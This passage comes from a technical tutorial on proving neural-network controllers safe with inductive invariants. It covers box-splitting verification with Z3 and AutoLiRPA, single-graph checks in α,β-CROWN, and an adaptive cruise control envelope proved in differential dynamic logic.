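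Any state s in Inv lies in some box pᵢ of the bridge. The verifier guarantees that ψᵢ contains every output of the network on pᵢ, including the action a = f(s). The pair (s, a) therefore satisfies pᵢ ∧ ψᵢ, which is one of the alternatives in the bridge, so the network condition holds.

ψᵢ can be wider than the exact range of outputs. The extra width makes the proof test harder to pass but cannot make the proof wrong. Leaving out possible outputs could make it wrong, so the proof relies on the verifier's bounds being correct despite rounding errors.

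The environment condition follows from the proof tests, which the algorithm runs on each alternative separately before adding it to the bridge. The bridge joins its alternatives with "or", so it implies something exactly when each alternative does. The tests don't depend on one another, so a computer can run them in parallel, as Zhou and Tripakis point out in the slides of their talk.

### The x-axis by hand

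The maze is simple enough to do the solver's work by hand. Take a box that runs from l to u in the x direction, and suppose the verifier has bounded a between α and β. The proof test treats every state in the box as possible together with every action in the range. The smallest next position is therefore l + 0.1α and the largest is u + 0.1β, and the box passes in the x direction exactly when

l + 0.1α ≥ 0.25 and u + 0.1β ≤ 0.95.

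The y direction gives two more inequalities of the same kind. In the exact maze, then, Z3's proof test amounts to four comparisons.

For the undivided candidate, l is 0.25 and u is 0.95, so the inequalities become α ≥ 0 and β ≤ 0, and the box passes only if a is 0 everywhere. Any controller that moves the point horizontally fails, however well it steers, so the algorithm has to split the box.

The first split cuts the x-axis at 0.60. The left half, from 0.25 to 0.60, passes if a lies between 0 and 3.5, and the right half, from 0.60 to 0.95, passes if a lies between −3.5 and 0. So the controller may push the point to the right only in the left half. A controller heading for the goal, which begins at 0.80, will normally still be pushing right at 0.60, in which case the right half fails and the algorithm has to split it again.

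To see how this continues, suppose a simple controller sets a = 2(0.85 − x), which steers towards the middle of the goal, and ignore the y direction. Each split then makes two boxes instead of four.

| Box in x | Range of a | Range of next x | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.95 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 0.23 to 1.07 | split at 0.60 |
| 0.25 to 0.60 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.30 to 0.72 | joins the bridge |
| 0.60 to 0.95 | −0.2 to 0.5 | 0.58 to 1.00 | split at 0.775 |
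| 0.60 to 0.775 | 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.615 to 0.825 | joins the bridge |
| 0.775 to 0.95 | −0.2 to 0.15 | 0.755 to 0.965 | split at 0.8625 |
| 0.775 to 0.8625 | −0.025 to 0.15 | 0.7725 to 0.8775 | joins the bridge |
| 0.8625 to 0.95 | −0.2 to −0.025 | 0.8425 to 0.9475 | joins the bridge |

Three splits are enough, and they give a bridge of four boxes. The real loop takes the whole interval into the range from 0.37 to 0.93, so the candidate was already inductive. The test without splits failed because it combined a point at 0.95 with a push of 1.2, which this controller gives only at 0.25. Each split rules out more of these false combinations.

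In a plot with x on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical axis, the weakest bridge, 0.25 ≤ x + 0.1a ≤ 0.95, is a band that slopes down to the right, and the controller is a curve inside it. The algorithm has to cover the curve with axis-aligned rectangles that stay within the band. Wider rectangles must be flatter, because a rectangle of width w can be at most 7 − 10w high. That is 3.5 for half the candidate's width and 0 for all of it. The rectangles can be wide where the curve runs through the middle of the band but must be narrow where it comes close to the edge. In the table, this happens at the right end of the curve, where the controller has to stop pushing before the point reaches 0.95.

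### How many queries a proof takes

In two dimensions, each split replaces one box with four, so after S splits the algorithm has created 4S + 1 boxes, counting the first. If it proves the candidate inductive, it has taken every box from the queue and called the network verifier once for each, for a total of 4S + 1 calls. The bridge contains only the boxes that passed, which excludes the S boxes that were split, so it has 3S + 1 boxes.

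The SMT solver runs a proof test on every box and a disproof test on each of the S boxes that failed and had to be split, for a total of 5S + 1 calls. The counts that Zhou and Tripakis report for their successful proofs all fit these formulas. For the smallest network in the exact maze, 12 splits took 49 verifier calls and 61 solver calls, so the bridge has 37 boxes.

### Results

As a baseline, Zhou and Tripakis gave Z3 the inductiveness formula for the network and the environment together, and stopped it after an hour. The table compares these times with those of the splitting algorithm, all in seconds. The box counts follow from the reported numbers of splits.

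| Network | One formula, exact | One formula, noisy | Splitting, exact | Splitting, noisy | Boxes in bridge, exact | Boxes in bridge, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 51.59 | 39.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 37 | 43 |
| 2×40 | 113.69 | 296.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 40 | 40 |
| 2×48 | 410.14 | 3,002.20 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 31 | 25 |
| 2×56 | 1,203.76 | over an hour | 0.42 | 0.46 | 25 | 28 |
| 2×64 | over an hour | over an hour | 0.76 | 0.61 | 46 | 37 |
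| 2×128 | over an hour | over an hour | 2.21 (disproved) | 1.43 | none | 85 |
| 2×256 | over an hour | over an hour | 1.68 | 1.18 | 82 | 70 |
| 2×512 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.04 | 2.30 | 181 | 136 |
| 2×1024 | over an hour | over an hour | 1.94 | 5.23 | 115 | 307 |

With a single formula, solving time grows much faster than the network. In the exact maze, going from 32 to 56 neurons per layer, a factor of 1.75, multiplies the time by 23. With 64 or more neurons per layer, Z3 never finished within the hour. The splitting algorithm settled all eighteen cases, proving seventeen and disproving one, and the slowest took just over five seconds.

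The running time depends almost entirely on the number of boxes. Dividing the total time by the number of verifier calls gives between 12 and 16 milliseconds per box for every network in the table. A graphics processor can bound a layer of 1,024 neurons about as quickly as a layer of 32, so most of the time probably goes to fixed overheads.

The number of boxes depends on how the network behaves near the edges of the candidate and on how tight the verifier's bounds are. Larger networks tend to need more boxes, but not consistently. In the exact maze, the network with 1,024 neurons per layer needed 38 splits and the one with 512 needed 60. In the noisy maze, the larger network needed 102 and the smaller one 45. Zhou and Tripakis trained only one network of each size for each version of the maze, so these results can't separate the effect of size from chance variation in training. Comparing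 the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of noise either, because they retrained every network for the noisy maze.

The baseline is also fairly weak. Z3 is a general solver running on an ordinary processor with default settings, while AutoLiRPA is a specialised program running on a graphics card. The experiments show that splitting the formula makes these two tools far more effective than Z3 alone, but they don't rule out that another program could handle the whole formula at once.

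### Disproving a candidate

A failed proof test leaves the candidate undecided. To disprove inductiveness, one needs a real step that leaves Inv. The disproof test finds one by requiring every step from the box to leave:

p(s) ∧ ψ(a) ∧ Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ not Inv(s′).

If this holds for some box, every state in the box is a real counterexample. At each state, the network's actual output lies in ψ, and the environment allows at least one next state, which must be outside Inv. The algorithm therefore returns the whole box.

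This happened once in the experiments, with the 2×128 network in the exact maze. By then, the algorithm had made 64 splits, creating 257 boxes, and had tested 160 of them. Of those, 95 had passed, 64 had been too mixed to decide, and one gave the disproof. The other 97 were still in the queue. The algorithm had made 225 solver calls, consisting of 160 proof tests and 65 disproof tests. Although a whole box of counterexamples existed for this network, Z3 on its own found none within an hour.

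The disproof test requires every step from a box to end outside Inv. In the exact maze, this is a minor restriction, because if a state's next position is clearly outside Inv, the positions reached from a small enough box around that state are outside too. In the noisy maze, smaller boxes may not help, because even a single state and action can lead to many next states. The test requires all of them to be outside Inv, although one is enough to break inductiveness.

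With the controller a = 15(0.95 − x) and b = 0, the algorithm would split forever on a candidate that fails almost everywhere. At c = 1, each step covers one and a half times the distance to the candidate's right edge, so every state to the left of that edge has a next state outside. At c = 0.5, the step covers three quarters of the distance and stays inside. Every state therefore has at least one next state in Inv, so no box can pass the disproof test. In the exact maze, the algorithm would disprove the same candidate as soon as it reached the boxes from 0.25 to 0.425 in the x direction, because every next position from there is beyond 1.03.

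For this kind of noise, one could easily repair the disproof test by fixing c at 1. A more general remedy is to try individual states. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) describes a verifier, ReluVal, that evaluates the network at the midpoint of each undecided box and stops if the output violates the property. Li and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN searches for violations by gradient descent, both before splitting and again on the smaller boxes. In a control loop, one would run the network at a single state, then use the SMT solver to check whether any next state is outside Inv. This check is tiny because numbers replace s and a. Zhou and Tripakis never needed it in their experiments, because the candidate was inductive for all nine of their noisy networks.

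### When the splitting ends

The algorithm finished in every experiment, and a short calculation shows what would guarantee that it always finishes. The calculation uses a result from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* about verifiers that compute bounds by interval arithmetic. For any ReLU network, there is a constant L such that a box of width w gives an output range of width at most Lw. Halving a box's width therefore halves the bound on the error it can cause.

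Suppose that every step from the candidate ends at least a distance ε inside its edges. Take a box of width w and any state in it with horizontal position x and action a. The right edge of the box is at most x + w, and the verifier's upper bound on the action is at most a + Lw. The largest next position in the proof test is therefore at most

(x + w) + 0.1(a + Lw) = (x + 0.1a) + (1 + 0.1L)w.

Since x + 0.1a is at most 0.95 − ε, the box passes on this side whenever w ≤ ε/(1 + 0.1L). The other three sides work the same way. So if the loop keeps some distance from the edges of the candidate, the algorithm finishes with a proof. The bound on w is conservative. For the controller a = 2(0.85 − x), L is 2 and ε is 0.02, so the bound is about 0.017, but boxes of width 0.0875 were narrow enough where the margin was smallest.

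The same reasoning applies to disproof in the exact maze. If some step ends a definite distance outside the candidate, any small enough box around its starting state passes the disproof test, and the algorithm will reach such a box as long as it takes boxes from the queue in the order they arrived. In the remaining case, no step leaves the candidate but some step ends exactly on its edge, and the algorithm may split boxes forever, as it would for the heated room with an invariant from 20 to 20.5 degrees. In the noisy maze, it may also run forever on candidates that are plainly wrong.

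Setting a smallest box size ensures that the search stops, but it can leave some boxes undecided. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, do this for networks that choose from a short list of actions. They divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find which actions are possible in each, so every cell has a set of actions, as in the bridge. They stop splitting a cell when only one action is possible or when it reaches the smallest size. If several actions are possible in a cell, they assume the worst one. They want an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so an undecided cell only loosens the bound, whereas a single undecided box prevents a proof of inductiveness.

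### Two reachability tools on the same networks

Zhou and Tripakis ran NNV and JuliaReach for 50 steps on the nine networks for the exact maze. A reviewer suggested this, and they don't present it as a systematic comparison. Both tools and the splitting algorithm succeeded on five of the networks, and the results on the other four were mixed.

| Network | NNV, 50 steps | JuliaReach, 50 steps | Splitting, all time |
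|---|---|---|---|
| 2×40 | not proved | safe | safe |
| 2×128 | safe | safe | candidate disproved |
| 2×512 | not proved | not proved | safe |
| 2×1024 | safe | not proved | safe |

Where NNV failed, its computed sets extended beyond the top right corner of the safe region, the corner nearest to the goal. Zhou and Tripakis describe the inductive invariant method as exact, although their algorithm also overestimates because it uses bounds on the network's outputs. A reachability tool's errors carry over to the next step, but this algorithm's don't, because it compares each result with Inv and then discards it. If the result is too large, the algorithm splits the box and tries again.

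JuliaReach doesn't support systems that move in discrete steps, so Zhou and Tripakis had the point move continuously for one unit of time at a horizontal speed of 0.1a and a vertical speed of 0.1b, which brings it to the same position as one discrete step. They also had to convert the networks to another file format. They compared each converted network with its original on a million random inputs, and the largest difference in output was around 10⁻⁶.

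Zhou and Tripakis write that their tool verified safety in all the tested scenarios, but for the 2×128 network it only showed that the candidate is not inductive. The two reachability tools certified this network, but only for 50 steps, so whether it is safe for all time remains open. The point may never reach the states from which it would leave the candidate. Even if it does leave, it may land in the strip (0.01 wide at the bottom and 0.03 on the other sides) between the candidate and the edge of the safe region. Some other inductive invariant might therefore still prove the network safe.

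### More than two dimensions

The maze has only two state variables, so halving a box along every dimension gives four pieces. In d dimensions it gives 2ᵈ pieces, so S splits take 2ᵈS + 1 verifier calls. A single split takes 1,025 calls in ten dimensions and over a million in twenty.

Suppose a proof needs boxes an eighth as wide as the candidate in every direction. In d dimensions that makes 8ᵈ boxes, which is 64 in the plane, 262,144 in six dimensions and about a billion in ten. At 13 milliseconds per box, as in the maze, the proof would take less than a second in the plane, almost an hour in six dimensions and more than five months in ten. In practice the algorithm leaves boxes large wherever it can, but it needs small ones wherever the loop comes close to the edge of the candidate. That edge has d − 1 dimensions, so the number of small boxes can still grow exponentially with d.

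*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that splitting the inputs becomes drastically less efficient as their number increases. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) recommends splitting for networks with few inputs, or when only a few of the inputs are uncertain. The second case rarely applies when proving inductiveness, because an invariant usually allows a range of values for every state variable.

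Cutting a box along one dimension at a time avoids the immediate jump to 2ᵈ pieces. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose the dimension in α,β-CROWN. The simpler one is to cut the longest side. The other takes the linear bound that the verifier has just computed, multiplies the size of its slope in each dimension by the width of the box in that dimension, and cuts where the product is largest, since that variable has the most influence on the bound. The verifier may never have to cut along variables that hardly affect the result, but if every variable matters, the number of boxes still grows exponentially.

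Other methods save work on each box. Katz and colleagues first run the network at the corners of a box. If the corners give different actions, the box needs splitting, so they skip the slow call to the verifier and use the corner values to decide which dimensions to cut. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses what a solver has learned about a box on the smaller boxes inside it. A combination of neuron states that is impossible in the whole box is impossible in every part of it, so the solver doesn't have to rule it out again. The experiments apply this to proofs about neural networks that control spacecraft.

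A verifier can also split a neuron into its two cases, on and off. The number of such cases depends on the size of the network and not directly on the number of state variables. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines both kinds of splitting. Its algorithm either cuts the state at some time step along one coordinate or fixes the sign of one neuron's input, and it processes many of the resulting cases at once on a graphics processor. The proofs cover a fixed number of steps, and Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability "the central obstacle" to verifying such control loops.

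## Checking the whole loop in one query with a newer network verifier

Zhou and Tripakis split the inductiveness check because the network verifiers they tried lacked basic operations and could not represent a nondeterministic environment, meaning one with several possible next states. They thought later verifiers might support more operations, but called nondeterminism an additional complication.

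The missing operations are now available. In their 2026 tutorial on using α,β-CROWN for control, Li and colleagues begin with a system whose next state is x + 0.1·NN(x), where NN is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. This is the maze's step in one dimension, and the sum takes one line of PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write their networks. Nondeterminism is also easier to handle now, because the tutorial treats an unpredictable disturbance as another input.

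### Controller, physics and invariant in one graph

α,β-CROWN works on a computation graph, a chain of elementary operations in which each one takes its inputs from earlier ones. A neural network is such a graph, and so is a formula from physics. For the maze, the graph starts with x and y, passes them through the neurons, multiplies the two outputs by 0.1 and adds them to x and y. Besides the usual network layers, the operations that Li and colleagues list include the four of arithmetic, powers, square roots, exponentials, logarithms, sines and cosines, and maximum and minimum.

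A box-shaped candidate invariant is inductive if this graph maps the box into itself. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) use α,β-CROWN to check this condition for controllers that they take as given, as a licensing authority would. They note that highly nonlinear systems seldom have box-shaped invariants, so they first train an invertible network to change the coordinates. They report a proven invariant for all 45 of their test systems.

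For other shapes, the tutorial encloses the invariant in a box and rewrites the implication with "or". Every state s in the box must satisfy

not Inv(s) ∨ Inv(s′),

where the graph computes s′ from s. Suppose Inv contains the states of a box B where some function V is below a limit ρ. The query then asks that V(s) ≥ ρ, or else that s′ lies in B and V(s′) < ρ. V can be a neural network as well, since it is only another part of the graph. The condition in the tutorial is slightly stronger, because V must also fall by a fixed fraction at each step, which proves that the system settles down as well as that it stays inside.

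### How the bounds pass through the loop

The controller a = 2(0.85 − x), which steered the point along the x-axis of the maze, shows what the single graph gains. As a ReLU network it is

a = 2n₁ − 2n₂, with n₁ = ReLU(0.85 − x) and n₂ = ReLU(x − 0.85),

so the graph for a whole step computes

x′ = x + 0.2n₁ − 0.2n₂.

The verifier works backwards from x′ to x and replaces each ReLU with a straight line. For an upper bound on x′, it needs an upper line for n₁, which has a positive coefficient, and a lower line for n₂, which has a negative one. Over the candidate, from 0.25 to 0.95, suitable lines are

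n₁ ≤ (6/7)(0.95 − x) and n₂ ≥ x − 0.85.

Substituting them gives, after rounding,

x′ ≤ 0.629x + 0.333.

The verifier substitutes the range of x only at this point. The right side is largest at x = 0.95, where it equals 0.93. The same procedure gives the lower bound x′ ≥ 0.771x + 0.177, whose right side is smallest at x = 0.25, where it equals 0.37. Every next position therefore lies between 0.37 and 0.93, which is the exact range, so one pass proves the candidate inductive without a split.

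Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm needs three splits for this controller because it treats the ranges of x and a as unrelated. In the single graph, x affects the output both directly and through the network, and these two contributions partly cancel before the verifier replaces them with ranges.

The heated room shows the same effect. Between 20 and 20.6 degrees, one of the thermostat's neurons is always on and the other always off, so the graph reduces to s′ = 32.5 − 0.6s and one pass bounds the next temperature between 20.14 and 20.5. The bridge for the invariant from 20 to 20.6 needed six boxes. For the tighter invariant from 20 to 20.5, no finite list of boxes works, but one pass again gives exact bounds, 20.2 and 20.5. However, the interface Li and colleagues describe accepts only strict inequalities, so it can't confirm a claim that holds with equality at one point.

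Physics often adds nonlinear operations of its own, and these need lines too. Take a product xy, where x is at least ℓ and y is at least m. Then (x − ℓ)(y − m) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ mx + ℓy − ℓm.

The error of this bound is (x − ℓ)(y − m), which is at most the width of one range times the width of the other. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the worst error to a quarter. When the bounds from one pass are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the input box as before, which now tightens the bounds on the physics as well as on the neurons. If it runs out of time before proving or refuting the claim, it returns "unknown".

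### The Van der Pol oscillator from start to finish

One of the tutorial's worked examples is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system that circles endlessly when nobody controls it. Its state consists of a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, and a neural network chooses a force u between −1 and 1:

dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + (1 − x₁²)x₂ + u.

The tutorial gives the code for the check. The measurements come from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), in which Li, Zhong and colleagues trained the controller together with a second network, V, whose output lies between 0 and 1. V is meant to be a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every run until the system comes to rest.

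In continuous time there is no next state, so a condition on the rate of change of V takes the place of inductiveness. The proof has two parts:

- Wherever V lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, V is falling.
- On the edge of the region examined, wherever V is at most c₂, the state is moving inwards.

If both hold, no run that starts in the set V ≤ c₂ ever leaves it, and every such run eventually enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. The set V ≤ c₂ is therefore the counterpart of an inductive invariant. In the model, the network reacts continuously, so the proof does not cover a controller that holds its output constant between readings.

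For the first part, the check runs as follows:

1. The graph takes x₁ and x₂ and computes the force u and the value V.
2. It computes dx₁/dt and dx₂/dt from the equations above.
3. α,β-CROWN extends the graph with the derivatives of V with respect to x₁ and x₂, using the chain rule.
4. The graph multiplies each derivative by the matching rate of change and adds the two products, which gives dV/dt.
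5. The query asks whether every state in the region satisfies dV/dt < 0 or V < c₁ or V > c₂.

In the 2025 paper's example, training started on a region from −1 to 1 in both variables and enlarged it to −6 to 6 in position and −8.5 to 8.5 in velocity. The verified thresholds were c₁ = 0.0106 and c₂ = 0.99. The proof has to leave out a small set around the rest point because the trained V might not have its minimum exactly there. This set covers about 0.025 percent of the region from which the controller brings the system to rest.

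The user doesn't have to guess the final thresholds. When the verifier finds a state where V is between them but not falling, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state and carries on. Every box it has already verified stays verified, because the new claim is weaker. The algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis, by contrast, stops at the first counterexample, and the user must then find a better candidate.

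Li and colleagues compared the time with that of dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic. The table shows times in seconds for four of their eight systems.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 3.94 | 39,265 |
| Path tracking, stronger steering | 2 | 3.77 | 114 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 76,443 | no result |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 209,504 | none given |

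For the Van der Pol oscillator, the times differ by a factor of about 10,000, four seconds against almost eleven hours. The factor is much smaller on the other five systems with two state variables, between 30 and 434.

This advantage disappears quickly as state variables are added. The cart-pole took 21 hours and the quadrotor took 58 hours, although the quadrotor proof covers much less. It shows only that no run leaves the set V ≤ 0.2, and to establish this the verifier checked a band of thickness 0.00001 just above that value. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, which has twelve state variables, there is no proof, only evidence from a million simulated runs.

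Neither the paper nor the tutorial gives the number of neurons in the Van der Pol networks, so we can't infer much from the four seconds about how well the method would work on larger networks. Unlike the maze controllers, these networks were also prepared for the check during training, which repeatedly searched for states that violate the claim and corrected the networks there.

### Disturbances as extra inputs

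In the noisy maze, the next position depends on x, y and the unpredictable factor c that shortens each movement. With c as a third input to the graph, each combination of inputs has exactly one next position, and the verifier checks whether that position stays in the candidate for every x, y and c in their ranges. This needs no new technique, because the verifier handles "for every c" the same way as "for every x". Li and colleagues state the general version for conditions on a function V. If the possible disturbances don't form a box, they enclose the disturbances in one and add an alternative to the "or" that is true for every point in the box that isn't a possible disturbance. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN in this way to verify conditions over a state x and two further inputs, w and d.

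This encoding also fixes the disproof test for the noisy maze. Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm would split boxes forever on the controller a = 15(0.95 − x). A search over x and c together only has to find one bad pair, such as x = 0.5 and c = 1, which takes the point to 1.175.

Each disturbance adds a dimension that the verifier may have to split. One number shared by both movements adds little computation, but a separate disturbance for each of ten sensors would turn a two-dimensional problem into a twelve-dimensional one.

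### What is still hard to encode

The four-state counter fits the new verifier less well than the oscillator does, although it looks simpler. This is because its environment resets when a ≥ 0 and otherwise adds one, and the tutorial's list of operations does not include a choice between two cases. One can move the choice into the claim instead. A reset always leads back into the invariant, so it is enough to check that every state satisfies a ≥ 0 or 0 ≤ s + 1 ≤ 3.

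The verifier, however, treats s as a real number. At s = 2.4, the controller built from two ReLUs outputs −0.2, so the counter would rise to 3.4 and the claim fails, although the counter never holds 2.4. Checking s = 0, 1, 2 and 3 separately avoids the problem here. A system with many integer variables would have far too many combinations to check this way, but an SMT solver accepts integers directly.

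The region must also be a finite box. An invariant that sets no upper limit on the distance to the car in front needs one, or a change of variables, before α,β-CROWN can check it.

Sampled controllers for continuous systems raise a different difficulty. Finding the exact next state requires solving a differential equation over the time the action stays constant, and many such equations have no closed-form solution. The graph can contain a numerical approximation, but the proof then covers only the approximation unless someone bounds its error and includes it as another disturbance.

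An environment may also be specified only as a relation, such as a set of inequalities the next state must satisfy, with no formula for computing that state. If the inequalities give a lower and an upper limit, a formula can use an extra input between 0 and 1 to select a point between them. More complicated relations may have no convenient formula of this kind, but an SMT solver can use them directly.

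### One query or two

Both methods split the state space into boxes, and both can use the same program to bound the network, but the single graph keeps more of the link between state and action. In the maze, once a box is small enough that no neuron switches on or off inside it, the whole step is linear there and the single graph gives exact bounds. The bridge method still combines every state in that box with every action in the range, so it may have to split further where the loop comes close to the edge of the candidate.

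This loss comes from building the bridge out of boxes. The two conditions on a bridge allow any relation between state and action, and α,β-CROWN can return the lines that it computes as well as the final ranges. For the maze controller above, the lines give

0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 ∧ 1.771 − 2.286x ≤ a ≤ 3.329 − 3.714x.

This one formula is a complete bridge for the x direction. The network condition holds because the lines bound the network's output, and an SMT solver can check the environment condition with a few linear inequalities. The bridge keeps enough of the dependence that no splits are needed, and it still separates the network from the physics.

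That separation is still useful even with a faster verifier. The environment condition contains no neurons, so any suitable program can prove it, including a proof assistant, which checks each step of a mathematical argument. With a single query, the same numerical program handles both the physics and the network, so the proof depends on that program treating every sine and product correctly. A single query must also be rerun in full after the network is retrained, whereas a bridge derived from the physics can be kept.

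No published test appears to compare the two routes on the same system. Zhou and Tripakis timed their method against Z3, and the 2025 paper timed α,β-CROWN against dReal, both general solvers given the whole formula. Running α,β-CROWN on the eighteen maze networks, with the movement and noise included in the graph, would compare the routes directly. Both would use the same bounding engine, so the test would show how much time the separation itself adds or saves.

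Zhou and Tripakis judged the undivided check infeasible with the tools of the time. A bridge was never logically necessary, because the inductiveness formula already states everything that must be proved. For a small system with smooth dynamics and bounded disturbances, one query may now be simpler. A bridge is still useful when the environment contains integers, unbounded quantities or relations that the verifier can't express, or when the same proof about the physics has to serve many networks.

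## Adaptive cruise control: deriving the bridge from the physics

The splitting algorithm for the maze builds its bridge from the outputs of one particular network, so a retrained network needs a new bridge. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from the physics instead. It first proves which actions are safe in which states, without any network, and then checks that the network chooses only those actions. Its running example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another in a single lane and must not hit it.

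The state consists of the gap p between the cars and the rate v at which the gap changes, which is negative while the follower is catching up. The front car drives at a constant speed, and the controller sets the follower's acceleration a. Between decisions, time is continuous:

dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −a.

The controller can choose any acceleration a from −B (full braking) to A. (The paper's formulas are inconsistent about the sign of a. Here a positive value means the follower speeds up.) The controller holds each choice until its next decision, at most T seconds later. The gap must stay positive at all times, including between decisions.

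Teuber and colleagues set T to 0.1 seconds and both A and B to 100. In metres per second squared, 100 is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, far more than an ordinary car can achieve. The numbers below therefore illustrate the method rather than real braking distances.

### The gap left after an emergency stop

Under full braking, a follower that is closing in at speed |v| needs |v|/B seconds to match the speed of the front car. During that time the gap shrinks by v²/(2B). Call what remains of the gap the reserve:

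r = p − v²/(2B).

A follower that is closing in can still avoid a collision exactly when its reserve is positive. This suggests the invariant r > 0, or equivalently 2Bp > v². This invariant implies p > 0, so the safety requirement holds.

Differentiating the reserve shows how an acceleration affects it:

dr/dt = v − (v/B)(dv/dt) = v(1 + a/B).

The bracket is never negative, because a cannot be less than −B. The reserve therefore shrinks only while the gap shrinks. Under full braking the reserve stays constant, so a follower that starts with a positive reserve keeps it by braking fully.

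In the paper's appendix, the invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², which allows a reserve of exactly zero. If the follower is closing in from such a state, then even with full braking the cars touch just as their speeds match, which violates p > 0. The second inequality must therefore be strict (2Bp > v²).

### Which accelerations are safe

Always braking is safe but useless as cruise control. The control envelope, which states the permitted actions, offers three choices:

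- Brake fully, with a = −B. This is always allowed.
- Coast, with a = 0, if 2B(p + Tv) > v².
- Choose any a from −B to A, if the reserve will stay positive for the next T seconds.

Coasting leaves v unchanged and changes the gap to p + Tv, so its condition requires a positive reserve after T seconds. For the third choice, the same requirement is

2B(p + Tv − ½T²a) > (v − Ta)².

When a gap of 5 metres is closing at 25 metres per second, p = 5 and v = −25. An emergency stop would use up 3.125 metres and leave a reserve of 1.875 metres, so the state is in the invariant. The table shows the effect of different accelerations over the next 0.1 seconds.

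| Acceleration a | Gap after 0.1 s | Closing speed after 0.1 s | Gap needed to stop | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 3.00 | 15 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| −50 | 2.75 | 20 | 2.000 | 0.750 |
| −20 | 2.60 | 23 | 2.645 | −0.045 |
| 0 | 2.50 | 25 | 3.125 | −0.625 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 35 | 6.125 | −4.125 |

Solving the inequality for a gives an upper limit of about −21.6. In this state the controller may choose any acceleration from −100 up to that value, so it cannot coast. If it brakes at only −20, the cars won't collide immediately, but by its next decision even full braking may be too late to prevent a collision.

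A positive reserve at the end of the interval is not always enough, because the cars could touch in between. Suppose that the gap is 3 centimetres, the closing speed is 2 metres per second and the controller brakes at −50. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 8 centimetres and growing, and the reserve is positive. But the speeds match after 0.04 seconds, and by then the gap has been reduced by 4 centimetres, one more than there was. The third choice therefore also requires at least one of these conditions:

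- v < Ta, so the gap is still shrinking at the end of the interval.
- v > 0, so the gap is growing at the start.
- v² < −2ap, so the gap is positive at its smallest.

In the first two cases, the reserve is lowest at one end of the interval, and both ends are already known to be safe. In the remaining case, the gap shrinks and then grows, and the last condition checks the turning point. Here v² is 4, which exceeds the −2ap value of 3, so the envelope rules out braking at −50.

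### Proving the envelope safe

Teuber and colleagues write the envelope and the physics as a program in differential dynamic logic, or dL, a logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. In dL, x′ means the rate of change of x, not its next value.

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | give x the value e |
| x := * | give x any value |
| ?Q | continue only if Q holds, otherwise discard the run |
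| x′ = f(x) & Q | follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q holds |
| α; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α* | repeat α any number of times |

With Coast and Choose for the conditions attached to the second and third choices, the envelope is

ctrl = (a := −B) ∪ (a := 0; ?Coast) ∪ (a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ Choose)).

The physics needs a clock c, which starts at zero after each decision:

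plant = c := 0; (p′ = v, v′ = −a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T).

The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. The safety claim is therefore

Init ⇒ [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0.

"After every run" also covers the moments between decisions. The differential equation may stop at any time up to T, so each of those moments is the end of some run. For the same reason, the proof covers a controller that makes some of its decisions early.

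KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL. To prove a claim about a loop, the user supplies an invariant and proves the usual three requirements, with inductiveness written as Inv ⇒ [ctrl; plant] Inv. KeYmaera X automates much of the detailed work. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies it to a controller for self-driving cars and describes tactics that call the Wolfram Engine, a commercial mathematics program, to solve differential equations and settle questions of real arithmetic. For differential equations without a closed-form solution, dL has other proof rules based on invariants.

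This proof, which involves no neural network, covers infinitely many controllers at once because the envelope lets a controller choose any permitted acceleration.

### From the envelope to a condition on the network

Teuber and colleagues call their method VerSAILLE, short for Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes. It has three steps:

1. Prove the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, using an invariant Inv.
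2. Turn the envelope into a formula Monitor(s, a), which holds only if the envelope allows action a in state s.
3. Use a network verifier to search for a state in Inv where the network's action violates Monitor.

If the search in step 3 proves that no such state exists, the loop with the network in it is safe for all time.

A method called ModelPlex performs the second step. Mitsch and Platzer developed it to check running systems against a verified model. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, ModelPlex starts from the claim that some run of a program leads from the old values of the variables to the new ones. It then simplifies this claim by logical proof until only arithmetic is left. For the cruise-control envelope, one can do this by hand. The first choice can produce the action a exactly when a = −B. The second can produce it when a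 = 0 and Coast holds, and the third when a lies between −B and A and Choose holds. Since the program may take any of the three, "or" joins the results:

Monitor = (a = −B) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ Coast) ∨ (−B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ Choose).

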